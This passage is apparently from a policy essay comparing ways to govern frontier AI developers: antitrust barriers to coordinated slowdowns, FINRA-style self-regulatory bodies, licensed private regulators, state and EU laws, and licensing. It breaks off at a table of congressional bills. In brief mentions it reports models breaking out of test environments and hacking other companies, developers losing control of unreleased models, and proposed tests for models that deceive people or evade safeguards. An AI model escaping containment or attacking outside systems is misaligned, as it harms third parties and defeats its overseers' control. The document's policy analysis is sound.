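Most of the Standards Authority's planned work resembles things competitors already do legally. In the example of the model three weeks from launch, the Authority could probably tell the developer that its safeguards fall short, and even withdraw its certificate. But solving the race problem would require a pact among the members to keep every model with inadequate safeguards off the market, and such a pact would invite a lawsuit.

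Talking about a slowdown was enough to prompt a lawsuit. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) reports the suit's claim that this could harm paying subscribers. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said his company would not wait for one. Several executives saying they favour a slowdown is not the same as an agreement, but the suit shows why their lawyers worry.

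A bipartisan bill introduced in July by Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, with two members of the House, would create a narrow exemption for companies that share information or coordinate delays to deal with listed dangers, such as weapons of mass destruction or losing the ability to switch an AI system off. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only for that purpose, and notify the Justice Department before joining a coordinated delay. Just Security considers abuse "highly unlikely" under these conditions, though its contributors' institute gave input to the bill's sponsors and supports the bill.

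In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of a panel of antitrust specialists opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and in February 2026 they opened an inquiry into new ones.

The Justice Department can also tell companies, in a business review letter, whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. Just Security objects that these letters often take months, but ProMarket, a competition-policy site, points out that the department sped up the process during the COVID-19 pandemic for companies cooperating on protective equipment. Neither guidance nor a letter would stop private plaintiffs from suing, as consumers did in September.

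### Companies that stay outside

Any member can leave a private body, and any company can decline to join. SpaceXAI has never joined the Frontier Model Forum, and Zuckerberg reportedly opposed the new body before it existed. Companies that expect the rules to burden them are the most likely to stay out, so a private body could bind mainly the developers that least need its rules.

Defenders can reply that there are few frontier developers, so even three members would cover much of the field. Leaving would be embarrassing, and it would become expensive if large customers began to require the certificate. Voluntary standards can also become law, as the companies' own frameworks did in California. The White House asked the companies to agree among themselves first, which suggests that officials might build on whatever they produce.

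These replies are weaker when applied to foreign developers. Meserole testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped shrink the lead to four to six months. If the members of an American body delayed a model for three weeks to finish its safeguards, they would lose a small part of that lead. If they paused for a year, developers outside the body would probably overtake them. So a private body could plausibly delay a particular model long enough to fix it, but it could not keep up a long pause without help from governments abroad.

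### Rules that suit the companies writing them

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, similarly argued that companies wanting both new regulations and an antitrust exemption were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* shows that the administration later took a similar position. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

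This can happen even if everyone acts in good faith. If every developer must spend $20 million a year on tests and audits, a company with $20 billion in revenue can easily afford it, while a start-up may have to close. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and security teams that strict rules would require.

Open-weight developers, which publish their models for anyone to download, cannot monitor or block misuse after release, so a standard that required continuous monitoring would rule out open-weight models altogether. Three companies that mostly sell access to closed models might sincerely think such a standard necessary, and they would also profit from it.

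The companies' best reply is that they can apply the rules only to the most capable models. Under the plans 李 describes, the first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many open-weight developers, and later assessments would cover them only if their models crossed a capability threshold. This protects small companies well behind the frontier. It does less for a company that is catching up, because the Standards Authority would set the threshold and the newcomer would have to follow rules it had no part in writing.

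That gives outsiders good reason to want a say from the start. INCITS, for example, has invited technologists, researchers and policymakers to help write its frontier standard. The Standards Authority could do the same and give small developers and independent experts votes on its rules, so that they could resist a requirement that raised costs without reducing danger. But no law would require the three founders to share control, and they could later take those votes away.

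## The case for an industry body supervised by the state

A private body of AI developers has two weaknesses that its members cannot fix themselves. Any company can leave when a rule becomes expensive, and an agreement to hold back unsafe models could break antitrust law. Congress could fix both by making the body a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) with compulsory membership, binding rules and government supervision. It has already authorised SROs for stockbrokers, futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

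The developers would still supply most of the knowledge and money. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages by letting it pay engineers about $1 million a year, charge the industry for its costs and skip the usual rulemaking procedure. But he argues that Congress has never given a government regulator this combination and has repeatedly given it to SROs. This slightly overstates the contrast, because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is funded by fees from those banks and pays above the normal civil-service scale, although far less than $1 million.

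### How FINRA works

Individual brokers and the firms that employ them must belong to FINRA. It has more than 3,200 member firms, according to Joseph Hoefer of the public-affairs firm Monument Advocacy (*Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, Washington Examiner, 2026). A company that sells its shares to the public can choose between stock exchanges with different rules, but a broker has no alternative to FINRA. As a result, FINRA's rules cover at least one side of almost every US securities trade.

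FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. A public governor may not have a significant business relationship with a member firm, while an industry governor must have worked with one recently.

FINRA's staff draft its rules on matters such as how firms treat customers, supervise employees and watch for money laundering. Minor changes take effect on publication, but for a major rewrite FINRA must first invite public comments and get the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. The SEC can also add to or delete a FINRA rule on its own initiative, although it rarely does.

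If FINRA's examiners find that a firm has been overcharging its customers, FINRA can order the firm to repay them, and can fine, suspend or expel it. The firm can contest the finding before a FINRA hearing officer and then appeal, eventually to the SEC and the courts. If FINRA does nothing, the SEC can take the firm to court itself. FINRA's budget is almost as large as the SEC's.

### FINRA's record

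The SEC did not always have this much control. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the government to hold its power in reserve, like a loaded shotgun "behind the door", and preferably never use it. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended supervised self-regulation to dealers who traded outside the exchanges, and they formed FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). According to the Cato Institute, experience then exposed gaps in these bodies' regulation of their members, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review their decisions, change their rules and enforce the law directly. Congress did not generally require dealers to join an SRO until 1983.

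Even with the stronger SEC, the NASD failed badly in the 1990s. Dealers on Nasdaq, the stock market that the NASD ran, quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers in many leading stocks almost never used odd eighths, such as one-eighth or three-eighths. If every dealer sticks to even eighths, the gap between their buying and selling prices cannot fall below 25 cents. Compared with a gap of one-eighth, this could cost an investor who bought and later sold 1,000 shares an extra $125.

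The NASD had not stopped its own members from profiting from the wider gap. In 1996 the SEC brought an enforcement action against it, and the reforms that followed gave public representatives a majority on its board. That majority may not last. *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reported in November that FINRA had asked the SEC to approve a board on which industry representatives would outnumber public ones.

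The other famous failure is Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, which collapsed in 2008. Madoff's brokerage was a member of FINRA, and he had once been chairman of Nasdaq. FINRA later created an office for whistleblowers. The SEC had also missed the fraud, despite receiving detailed warnings, so the case doesn't show that direct government regulation works better.

More recent critics say FINRA is too lenient. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) also cites research by SLCG Economic Consulting on FINRA's power to label a high-risk brokerage "restricted". FINRA gave no firm the label in the first year, whereas SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG has an interest in finding misconduct because it advises law firms that sue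 over securities, but the gap between its count and FINRA's is large.

The SEC has compared SROs with the alternatives several times and concluded that their expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh the risk of capture. The SEC has a stake in this conclusion, because it would need nearly twice its budget to do FINRA's work itself. *Financial Crises Teach Us ...* (Steele, 2026), written for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, is more cautious and concludes from finance that SROs can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

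### Four plans for an AI equivalent

The idea of a FINRA for AI spread quickly in the summer of 2026, partly because developers disliked what the government was doing instead. In June the Trump administration imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return with no established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI also changed a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the demands excessive. A standing body with published rules would make their launches more predictable, which is a reason to want one whether or not it makes AI safer.

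Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), published that same month, proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, that would begin by checking procedures. Each developer would publish a safety framework, and outside auditors would report once a year on whether the developer had followed it. Before releasing a substantially new model, the developer would also attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework and applied appropriate standards. Audits against common technical standards would begin once the FARO had adopted some. Until then, the FARO would mostly hold developers to rules they had written themselves, and a developer with a vague framework would have little trouble passing.

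Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, went further the next month in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which described a standards body that would work in two phases. In the first, developers would volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. In the second, a frontier model would have to pass the tests before anyone could deploy it in the American market. The tests would check for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for attempts to deceive people or get around safeguards. The body would develop its first tests with the companies, but would eventually keep some tests secret so that developers could not train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the developers if the danger seemed to require one.

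Hassabis did not set a date for the second phase, which would follow once the tests had proved "effective and robust". The companies would have an interest in arguing that this had not happened yet. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who accepted the practical case for starting with volunteers, called for independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a precise plan for making the system mandatory. Hoefer finds the voluntary start reassuring because brokers had one too. But 45 years passed between the Maloney Act and compulsory membership, and Hassabis thinks AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain is probably only a few years away.

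Thomas has worked out the most detailed design. He worries that an SRO would write one set of rules to satisfy the law and then stop. In his design, the supervising agency could therefore request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and impose its own if the SRO's answer was inadequate. Enforcement staff would inspect a developer's work from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, and even models that a company used only internally would have to pass safety tests. Each developer would also appoint safety officers who could report directly to the SRO's board. If the SRO licensed these officers, one who signed off on a bad test could lose the license they needed for their next job.

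In April, Thomas wanted a new supervising agency, a board seat for every member company, and the existing Frontier Model Forum as the self-regulatory organization (SRO). By July he had changed parts of this plan. He thought a new agency would be the hardest option to get through Congress and might take years to set up, and he wanted members to elect a smaller number of industry governors.

The fourth plan came from inside the administration. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report, described a proposal Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop. It would create an independent regulator reporting to the SEC, and Wall Street firms and AI companies would jointly set the standards. Banks wanted a role because they feared AI-assisted cyberattacks. The report left open how the regulator would test models and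 who would pay for it.

| | Thomas (July) | Google's FARO | Hassabis | Plan linked to Bessent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins? | Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations; foreign firms must obey but get no vote | Developers of frontier models, with the same threshold until a test of capability replaces it | Volunteers at first; later, any developer that wants to deploy a frontier model in the US | Not specified |
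| Who supervises? | An office built from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department | Possibly Commerce, Treasury or Energy | The federal government, with no agency named | The SEC |
| Who sits on the board? | Independent governors, outnumbering industry ones by two or three | Independent directors and industry representatives, in no stated proportion | An independent majority, plus industry, government and open-source representatives | Not specified |
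| Who can block a release? | The SRO, with appeals to the supervisor and the courts | No explicit power to block; the developer attests that it followed its framework | Nobody at first; later, a model must pass the body's tests | Not specified |

The last row matters most for the race problem. During Hassabis's first phase, a developer could still launch a model that had scored badly on a biological-weapons test. It could also do so under Google's early audits if its own framework allowed it. Only Thomas's design and Hassabis's second phase would guarantee that its rivals had to wait too. Axios noted that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants that guarantee from the first day, but wants a government agency to provide it.

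None of the four plans had become law by early December, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were going ahead with a body that had no government oversight. Thomas thinks the president could build part of an SRO without Congress. The Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and protect those companies from antitrust claims. Federal agencies could then refuse to buy from developers that ignored the agreed standards, though a developer that did not need government contracts could still stay out.

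### Private regulators with a state licence

Companies cannot choose their regulator under a supervised SRO, but they can in the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark propose. Hadfield and Clark hope that competition will lead private regulators to invest in better methods of inspection. For example, a private regulator of self-driving cars might collect data from the vehicles continuously and use machine learning to spot risky behaviour. They doubt that public agencies would ever invent such tools. They also expect private regulators to hold licences in several countries, so that a developer could satisfy several governments through one regulator. When they wrote, Hadfield was advising OpenAI and Clark had co-founded Anthropic.

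A second version makes the scheme voluntary and offers companies legal protection for joining. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a government commission that would license private bodies to set safety standards. A developer that opted in would submit to a yearly audit. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of its models could not sue it for damages. If a criminal used a certified company's model to defraud a pensioner, the pensioner could sue the criminal but not the company.

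The protection would not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as a model that escaped from a test and attacked outsiders. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose owners do not pay for frauds that customers commit by phone. He also argues that without this protection, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would set the first safety standards through individual lawsuits.

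Still, the bargain would leave many victims without full compensation, since most criminals cannot afford large damages. Ball suggests that legislators could limit the protection to harms below, for example, $500 million. That would preserve some pressure on companies to prevent disasters.

In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman favour a milder reward. They describe a bill in Ohio under which courts would presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if it had submitted to a licensed "independent verification organization". A victim could still win by proving otherwise. Insurers might also charge verified developers less, and large customers might refuse to buy from unverified ones. Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes this model. Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his paper.

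California's SB 813 would apply a similar idea. A state commission would set standards and license verification organisations, which could give liability benefits to the developers they approved. The bill was still pending in April 2026, when Thomas criticised it for leaving participation voluntary and giving AI companies no direct role in writing the standards. The bill's two-year legislative session ended on 30 November, so if it had not passed by then, its supporters need a new bill.

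### Stopping companies from choosing the easiest checker

Hadfield and Clark rely on the government's power to revoke regulators' licences, and on competing regulators to expose one another, to counter developers that seek out a lenient regulator. They admit that government oversight can fail. Before the financial crisis of 2008, credit-rating agencies gave high ratings to bad investments, and no government body formally oversaw them. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, the US aviation regulator had too little money to supervise the checks it had delegated.

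Hadfield and Clark reply that a government could concentrate on perhaps 5 or 10 private regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies. That would make AI in hiring or banking easier to oversee. But there are only a few frontier developers, so the government could end up overseeing as many regulators as companies. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three developers would be too few to support a competitive market.

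Ball proposes a cleverer safeguard. If the commission found that a private body had ignored violations, it would revoke the body's licence, and every developer the body had certified would lose its legal protection. A careful company would therefore avoid a lax body, because it could lose its own protection over another client's violations.

This depends on companies taking the threat seriously. Suppose the lenient body saves each client $20 million a year, and losing the protection would cost a client $500 million. A client is then better off with the lenient body if it thinks the yearly chance of revocation is below 4%, and a company that has never seen one might well think so. The commission would also hesitate to expose two or three of the country's leading developers to lawsuits overnight, especially if only one of them had done anything wrong. Thomas adds that the peer pressure weakens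 further if some bodies have very few members, which Ball's scheme would allow.

Independent verification organisations would have to show the government in advance that their methods were rigorous and that AI companies did not influence them. This suits rare catastrophes better than counting accidents does, because the government can judge the organisations without waiting for a catastrophe. But officials would have to understand the tests well enough to recognise weak methods.

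A single SRO avoids the problem because companies can't switch, but it gives them all an interest in making the same regulator lenient, as the Nasdaq dealers did. The Cato Institute proposes splitting the job among several specialised bodies, each answering to an agency with expertise in its field. The cybersecurity body would answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and the biology body to the health department. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier and set a minimum standard of testing. Cato acknowledges that companies might still try to fall under whichever body seemed easiest. A company whose general-purpose model can both write malware and explain virology would have less room to do so, because the model would presumably need to satisfy both bodies.

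### Public power in private hands

Some lawyers think Congress cannot create an AI SRO with real power. Under the *private nondelegation doctrine*, Congress may let a private organisation help exercise coercive government power only if public officials supervise it and have the final say.

FINRA already ran into this limit when it tried to expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, through a fast-track procedure. In 2024 a federal appeals court concluded early in the case that FINRA probably could not expel the firm before the SEC had reviewed the merits. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026, according to the Washington Examiner, a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge. Hoefer concludes that an SRO can survive in court if the government's review is genuine.

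The Cato Institute argues that a private body under loose supervision exercises public power without accountability, while one under tight supervision acquires the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. Thomas's plan illustrates the problem. His April version let updates to test benchmarks take effect at once. In July he wrote that, under the doctrine, the supervisor must approve every new SRO rule before it takes effect. How quickly the SRO could act would depend on how much it could change without writing a new rule.

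Timing would matter even more when the SRO wanted to block a model. If its decision took effect only after the agency had reviewed it, the developer could launch in the meantime and possibly cause harm that cannot be undone. If the launch had to wait for the review, the company would face a heavy penalty before any public official had considered the case, which resembles what the court disliked in Alpine. Cato suggests fixed deadlines for the agency and a statutory rule on whether a model may launch with temporary safeguards during an appeal. Congress could also require the agency itself to approve each frontier release on the SRO's advice. That would probably be safer in court, but the agency would then need to act within days.

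Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, raises a more radical objection, that FINRA itself is unconstitutional because of how its officials are appointed. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president, with the Senate's consent, to appoint officials who exercise significant executive power, although Congress can allow simpler procedures for less senior ones. FINRA's officials enforce federal law but were not appointed in this way. Morgan's employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, has made this argument to a court in another case about FINRA.

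This is an advocate's argument, and FINRA is still operating. But the argument challenges the board's independence, the feature that Thomas values most. He wants only the board to be able to remove its members, because the president can now dismiss the heads of supposedly independent agencies. If courts required presidential appointments to an AI SRO, the board would lose much of that independence.

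### A regulator with a dozen members

FINRA can expel one of its 3,200 brokerages, and the customers will find another. Thomas expects an AI SRO to have perhaps a dozen members. Expelling one of them could shut down a service that millions of people and much of the government rely on. The SRO and its members would know this, so the threat of expulsion would be weaker.

Thomas answers that a small membership is also easier to watch. Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers, whereas a frontier developer attracts constant attention. Members would also want the SRO to inspect their rivals, since any given rule is harder for some companies to follow than for others, and those that can follow it easily gain when the SRO enforces it. This is plausible when one developer cuts corners, but it fails when all of them prefer a weak rule. The Nasdaq dealers competed with one another every day, yet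 they all benefited from the wide price gap.

He also tries to make the SRO less dependent on any single developer's money. Companies that sell computing power would pay a levy and pass the cost on to their customers. But Google both sells computing power and develops frontier models, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic. The levy would spread the cost more widely, but the SRO's budget would depend just as much on the industry's largest companies.

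The rules for choosing the board could do more harm. Under Thomas's plan, a candidate for an independent seat would need majority support from both the independent governors and the industry governors, because he wants independents whom the industry respects. In practice, a majority of the industry governors could reject anyone who had criticised developers too sharply. A board with a simple majority of independent governors would protect the public better if the companies could not veto candidates for those seats.

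Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, warn that even a public majority can drift towards the industry as its members acquire conflicts of interest. They propose dividing the funding by purpose instead. AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but only neutral funders could pay for deciding what counts as safe. Established research and civil-society organisations would carry out the evaluations, and the companies would have to commit to funding and access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. This would make the SRO more independent, but it gives up some of the appeal of industry funding, because part of the money would have to come from neutral sources.

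### What the supervisor can see

All of these safeguards depend on a supervisor that can tell when the SRO is failing. The SEC has long overseen SROs, but it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. CAISI has more of this expertise but has never been a regulator, and its director resigned in July after about three months.

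Supporters of an SRO can reply that the supervisor needs less expertise than a direct regulator would. It would review rules, hear appeals and investigate complaints, while the SRO's staff did most of the testing. This works only if the supervisor learns of problems. The economists who exposed the Nasdaq dealers were outsiders who used published prices, so they needed no access from the NASD or the SEC. But the results of safety tests are usually secret. Under Google's plan, final audit reports would go confidentially to the FARO, to protect trade secrets and stop attackers from exploiting what the auditors found.

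Some secrecy is unavoidable. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA inspection has produced information that was itself a national-security asset, but a frontier AI evaluation soon would. A body with early access to every leading model would also be an obvious target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the company, and classified details of dangerous abilities. They also want the body to say that its early results are provisional, because the science of testing models is immature. An outsider could repeat the work of the two economists only if the SRO published, besides its ratings, how it tested each model and, where safe, the results behind the rating.

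## The case for government rules and enforcement

Any arrangement that can force a company to stop a launch, including a supervised SRO, gets that power from the state. Supporters of direct government regulation ask why companies should then help write the rules. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, argued that "no industry gets to police itself" when she and two colleagues outlined a bill in November. She complained that companies were writing their own rules while their models broke out of test environments and hacked other companies (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Tom Wheeler used to chair the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone and broadcasting companies. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, he stresses the need to ensure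 that AI laboratories' decisions serve the public interest.

A law also binds developers that would never join a private body. *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (Brookings, 2024) warned of a "race to the bottom" without universal, enforceable standards, because some companies would cut corners and leave society to bear the damage. A law also avoids the antitrust problem, because a company that delays a model to comply with federal law has made no agreement with its rivals. However, Congress can keep a foreign model off the American market but cannot stop a laboratory in China from training it.

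Governments can also demand evidence. A voluntary auditor sees only what its contract allows, but a public authority can order a company to hand over emails, question its executives under oath and punish them for lying. In September 2026, groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies complained in a joint letter to the Senate that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models (ARI, 2026). The groups asked for mandatory independent audits and for binding safety standards set by the government, "not AI companies".

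### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Even Hadfield and Clark, who want private regulators to do most of the inspecting, would have the government decide how much risk is acceptable. The people who would bear that risk have a claim to a say in this, and voters can remove a legislator who decides badly but not OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group or the board of an industry body.

Legislating is slow partly because lawmakers have to hear from people who disagree. In *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*, Alyssa Wong counts this as a benefit and worries that companies will otherwise define words such as "fair" and "responsible" to suit themselves. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, want the rules to represent civil society, people who use AI and people affected by it.

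This is a strong argument about who should set the danger level, but it does not show who should run the tests. Democratic accountability can also be weak. Voters do not choose the officials who would interpret a statute, and an epidemic that began with an American model would kill people abroad who cannot vote in American elections. Still, a private board is accountable to even fewer of the people at risk.

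### What existing law already does

American authorities already have some power over frontier developers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices in almost any industry. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law. The subpoenas reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios.

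This power gives some legal weight to voluntary promises. If a company tells its customers that it tests every model for a particular danger and then skips the test, the FTC can treat that as deception. But a company that honestly describes a weak policy has not deceived anyone. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act. It must first get an order against the company, and can then seek penalties if the company violates it.

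Private citizens can also go to court. The class action over the Hugging Face hack concerns a past event, but other plaintiffs want to prevent future harm. In November, Claims Journal reported that Public Citizen, which also signed the letter to the Senate, and other non-profits had sued five developers in San Francisco. They asked the court to use California's law on unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, and cited statements by the companies' own leaders about the danger to humanity. No statute specifies how capable a model must be before it is too dangerous to build. Supporters of new legislation would rather have lawmakers set that limit before a dispute reaches court.

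### Making companies follow their own policies

California took a modest approach in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks and what it does about them. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

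Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law's other main duties. Before releasing a new model, a developer must publish a report on its capabilities, its intended uses and the results of its risk assessments. The developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. It must also give employees a confidential way to raise safety concerns, and may not retaliate against employees who raise them.

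In the example of the model three weeks from launch, suppose the developer's own framework required stronger safeguards for a model that gives this much help with biological weapons. Under SB 53, launching without them would break the law as well as a promise, and California's attorney general could sue. The law sets no limit of its own on how much help a model may give. The penalty is also low for a company of this size. The developer could earn an extra $300 million by launching a month early, and would risk $1 million if a court treated the launch as a single violation. The legislature cut the maximum penalty from $10 million before passing the bill.

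A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its general guarantee to hold back dangerous models, which the law did not require it to keep. SB 53 makes it harder for a company to ignore its framework quietly, but gives it little reason to adopt a strict one.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. Illinois has passed a frontier-safety statute too.

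| Law | Which developers have the fullest duties? | How soon must they report serious incidents? | Maximum penalty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Those with a model trained using more than 10²⁶ calculations and yearly revenue above $500 million | 15 days, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, defined much as in California | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
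| EU AI Act | Those whose models pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ calculations | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties in force since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

The reporting deadlines apply only to events that the law counts as incidents. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the state laws require actual harm for some kinds of incident, whereas a federal draft from June did not. In California, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that breaks into another company's computers during a test, as several did in 2026, may therefore not count as this kind of incident.

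Laws of this type turn the companies' voluntary practices into legal duties. Wong warns that industry rules can become law while still reflecting the companies' original priorities. Legislators who know little about the technology may not notice what the companies left out.

How much these laws achieve will also depend on how officials apply them. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

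### Duties that do not depend on a company's promises

The European Union's AI Act sets some duties directly. The developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must test the model, including by attacking it, and assess and reduce the risks. The developer must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A developer with a lax policy could comply with California's SB 53 by following that policy, but it would break EU law if the policy left serious risks unaddressed.

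The Act does not specify how much testing or risk reduction is enough. Much of that detail is in a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted the code, with comments from hundreds of companies, researchers and campaign groups. A developer that signs it writes a safety framework, sets levels of risk in advance and decides which it will accept. Before launching a model, the developer sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must show in some other way that it meets its duties under the Act.

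In Europe, too, the company drafts its own thresholds, but a public authority can find them inadequate. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, testing models itself and ordering companies to restrict or withdraw them. For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $600 million, twice what the company in the earlier example could gain by launching early.

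The code is meant to fill the gap until Europe has formal technical standards for these models. The EU usually gets such standards from CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of national standards bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in 2025 that more than half the members of CEN and CENELEC's joint AI committee worked for companies or consultancies. So far, that committee has worked mainly on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, rather than on frontier models.

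Committee members can strongly influence what the law requires in practice, because a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. If a standard required two weeks of attacks on each new model when four would find many more weaknesses, a company that stopped after two would have a good legal defence. The Commission has some control because it requests the standards and can refuse to recognise a poor one. It oversees the standards bodies much as the SEC oversees FINRA, except that companies do not have to join them.

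### Approval before release

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed a licence modelled on aviation. An American aircraft manufacturer cannot sell a new airliner for passenger service until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. The manufacturer must show that the aircraft meets the government's safety standards through analysis, ground tests and flights. If a dangerous fault appears later, the FAA can ground every aircraft of that type.

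A licence shifts the burden of proof to the developer. Under SB 53, California must show, probably after the launch, that a developer departed from its framework. Under a licensing law, the developer in the biological-weapons example would have to convince the agency that its safeguards worked before it could release the model. Its rival would face the same test, so neither could gain by being less careful.

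The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much power licensing gives a government. After two crashes, the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months, which no voluntary industry body could easily have done to one of its largest members. But the FAA had also certified the design, and it grounded the aircraft only after several other countries had. The value of a licence depends on how well the regulator examines the product, and critics doubt that governments can examine frontier models well enough.

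Wheeler (2024), in *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers*, called AI licensing, which OpenAI's Sam Altman and others were promoting, impractical and anti-competitive. He instead wanted a dedicated regulator to develop and enforce technical and behavioural standards. The practical objection has some merit. According to the FAA, certifying a new type of aircraft can take five to nine years, whereas an AI agency would have to decide in weeks, and without the decades of accident investigations that aviation examiners can draw on. A threshold high enough to exempt small developers would reduce the harm to competition, but a company would still face the full cost of a licence just as it was catching up with the leaders.

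Models also change more often than aircraft designs. A developer might retrain a model slightly or connect it to new tools every few weeks, and a law would have to specify which changes need a new licence. Developers might put off fixing faults if every update needed one, but if few did, a company could get approval for a cautious version and then make it much more capable.

A licence that covered only public release would not address some of the danger. Several of the 2026 break-ins happened during testing, and a developer can use a powerful model inside the company for months before selling it. Aircraft manufacturers need permission even for test flights, and a similar rule for AI would have to apply before release.

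### Three proposals in Congress

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals to regulate frontier developers, and none was law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
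|---|---|---|---|
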